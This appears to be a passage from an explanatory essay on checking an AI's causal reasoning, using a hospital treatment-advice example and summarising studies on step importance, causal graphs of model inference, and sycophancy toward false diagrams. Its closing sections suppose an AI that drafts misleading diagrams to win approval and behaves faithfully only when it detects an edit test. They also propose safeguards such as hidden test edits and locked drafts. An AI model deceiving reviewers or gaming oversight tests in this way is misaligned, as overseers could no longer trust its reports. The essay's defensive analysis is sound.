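A reader can't easily tell which steps in a model's reasoning affected its answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured each step's importance by restarting the reasoning 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it. In one geometry problem, two steps began with "Alternatively" and proposed checking for an error. One made no difference, while the other raised the chance of reaching the model's final answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models that judged the steps' importance from the text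 alone did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was possible. An overseer who wants to know whether the advice depends on a particular arrow in the diagram should therefore delete the arrow and rerun the system.

### Drawing the model's own inference

Researchers can also make a causal diagram of the model itself. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, did this for three models on three tasks: diagnosing a disease from a patient's description, judging whether a film review was positive, and choosing the better of two replies to a question. Their method works as follows:

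1. Record the model's own answers, whether or not they are right.
2. Have the model name concepts that distinguish one answer from another, such as sensitivity to light for migraine, and mark them in each text.
3. Have it rewrite each text to change one concept at a time. "A strong headache that gets worse in the light" might become "a strong headache since this morning".
4. Discard any rewrite that misses its target or alters more than one or two other concepts. Use the accepted version as the start of the next rewrite, which produces a chain.
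5. Run a search algorithm on all the texts to find which concepts affect one another and which affect the answer.

For the hospital's AI, such a graph might show that the word "deaths" strongly affects the advice and that severity doesn't. The doctor would learn that the AI tends to ignore severity, which even a correct diagram of the patients couldn't show.

Nobody knows the true graph of a model's inference, so the researchers tested whether the concepts with arrows into the answer predicted it better than other sets of concepts. On average, they did in every test, though often only slightly. For Gemini-2-Flash's diagnoses, the graph's concepts predicted the answer 67% of the time, compared with 61% for other sets and 33% for guessing. The models used similar concepts for diagnosis, but the arrows between those concepts differed, so a graph made for one model shouldn't be used to audit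 another.

The method also relies on the model under examination to name the concepts, mark them and write the new texts, so the graph will omit any concept the model fails to name. The researchers required every influence of the text on the answer to pass through the named concepts. If the model reacted to something else, such as a particular doctor's writing style, the graph could not show it.

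### When the supplied diagram is wrong

An AI that follows its diagram faithfully will also follow a wrong one. In *因果推論におけるLLMの構造的迎合の定量化とプロンプトによる抑制*, a Japanese conference paper on "structural sycophancy", Igarashi and Ichikawa (2026) gave four models deliberately false diagrams. All five scenarios, including hiring and hospital admission, involved a collider, because the data covered only people who had been selected. Neither of the two variables affected the other, but the false diagrams showed the first causing the second, the second causing the first, or selection causing both.

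The researchers compared three prompts. In the first, they told the models to treat the diagram as correct even if the statistics seemed to conflict with it. In the second, they asked the models to check the diagram, propose a minimal repair and give conclusions from both versions. In the third, they asked for the same check and repair, but for conclusions from the repaired version only. They scored over-reliance as the share of a model's causal claims that matched the false diagram, minus the share that matched the true one.

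All four models relied on the false diagram less when asked to check it. But the baseline prompt ordered them to comply, so their compliance there is weak evidence of what they would do without the order. Most of the models also made fewer causal claims when they checked, which accounts for part of the improvement. With the last prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4.1-mini kept their low scores, while Gemini 2.0 Flash went back to relying more on the false diagram.

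The hospital needs an AI that objects to a wrong diagram but doesn't quietly replace it. The hospital could first ask the AI for objections and have the doctor accept or reject each one. The program would then compute the answer from the approved diagram. If the AI still disagreed, its objection would stay on the record for another doctor to read but wouldn't change the answer.

### Could a model draft a diagram to win approval?

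These studies found models that ignored edits to their own work and models that seemed to settle on an answer before their text revealed it. Neither behavior requires an intention to deceive, and none of the studies found a model drawing a misleading causal diagram to get a plan approved. But a capable AI trained or rewarded for getting its plans through review might learn to produce whatever diagrams reviewers accept.

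The nearest evidence is about training and comes from *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026), which planted false reasoning in the output of 12 open reasoning models and classified 49.7% of the results as unfaithful, mostly because the reasoning and the answer took different positions without explanation. Comparisons within model families suggested that adding reinforcement learning could lower faithfulness, making a model's stated reasons a worse guide to its answers, even when accuracy didn't fall. That training mainly rewarded correct answers, so the study doesn't show what happens when the reward is a reviewer's approval.

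Computing the answer from the diagram would not remove the danger. Suppose training had left the hospital's AI with a tendency to argue against the treatment. It could omit severity, and the program would report 18 points of harm. If the doctor then added severity, the answer would correctly fall to zero. The system would pass the edit test even though the AI had chosen the original diagram because it showed harm. In the simpler design, an AI that recognised the edit test might also follow the diagram during the test and ignore it at other times. Overseers could make that harder by hiding test edits among ordinary reviews.

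Such a model's reasons for each arrow and its stated confidence would lose much of their value as checks, because they would come from the same model that produced the misleading diagram. A second copy of the model might share the same tendency. Checks that draw on information from outside the model would be more useful. A doctor who listed the causes before seeing the draft could still include severity, and a negative control or a randomised trial could still show that the apparent harm is false.

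The hospital could also make it harder for the AI to choose a diagram based on the answer it produces. The AI would draft the diagram before seeing any data on deaths, and the hospital would save every draft and lock the approved version before running the program. An AI that knew the subject well might still guess how leaving something out would change the answer, but it couldn't try several diagrams and submit the one with the most convenient answer.

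Probes like those of Boppana and colleagues might offer a check that doesn't rely on the AI's own account. If a probe could read "stop the treatment" from the AI's internal activity before the AI had drawn any arrows, the diagram would probably not be the source of the advice. This has not been tried with causal diagrams. Boppana and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and needed full access to the models' internals, which a hospital that rents its AI would not normally have. An early answer also wouldn't prove bad intent, since an experienced doctor may know what to advise before drawing anything.
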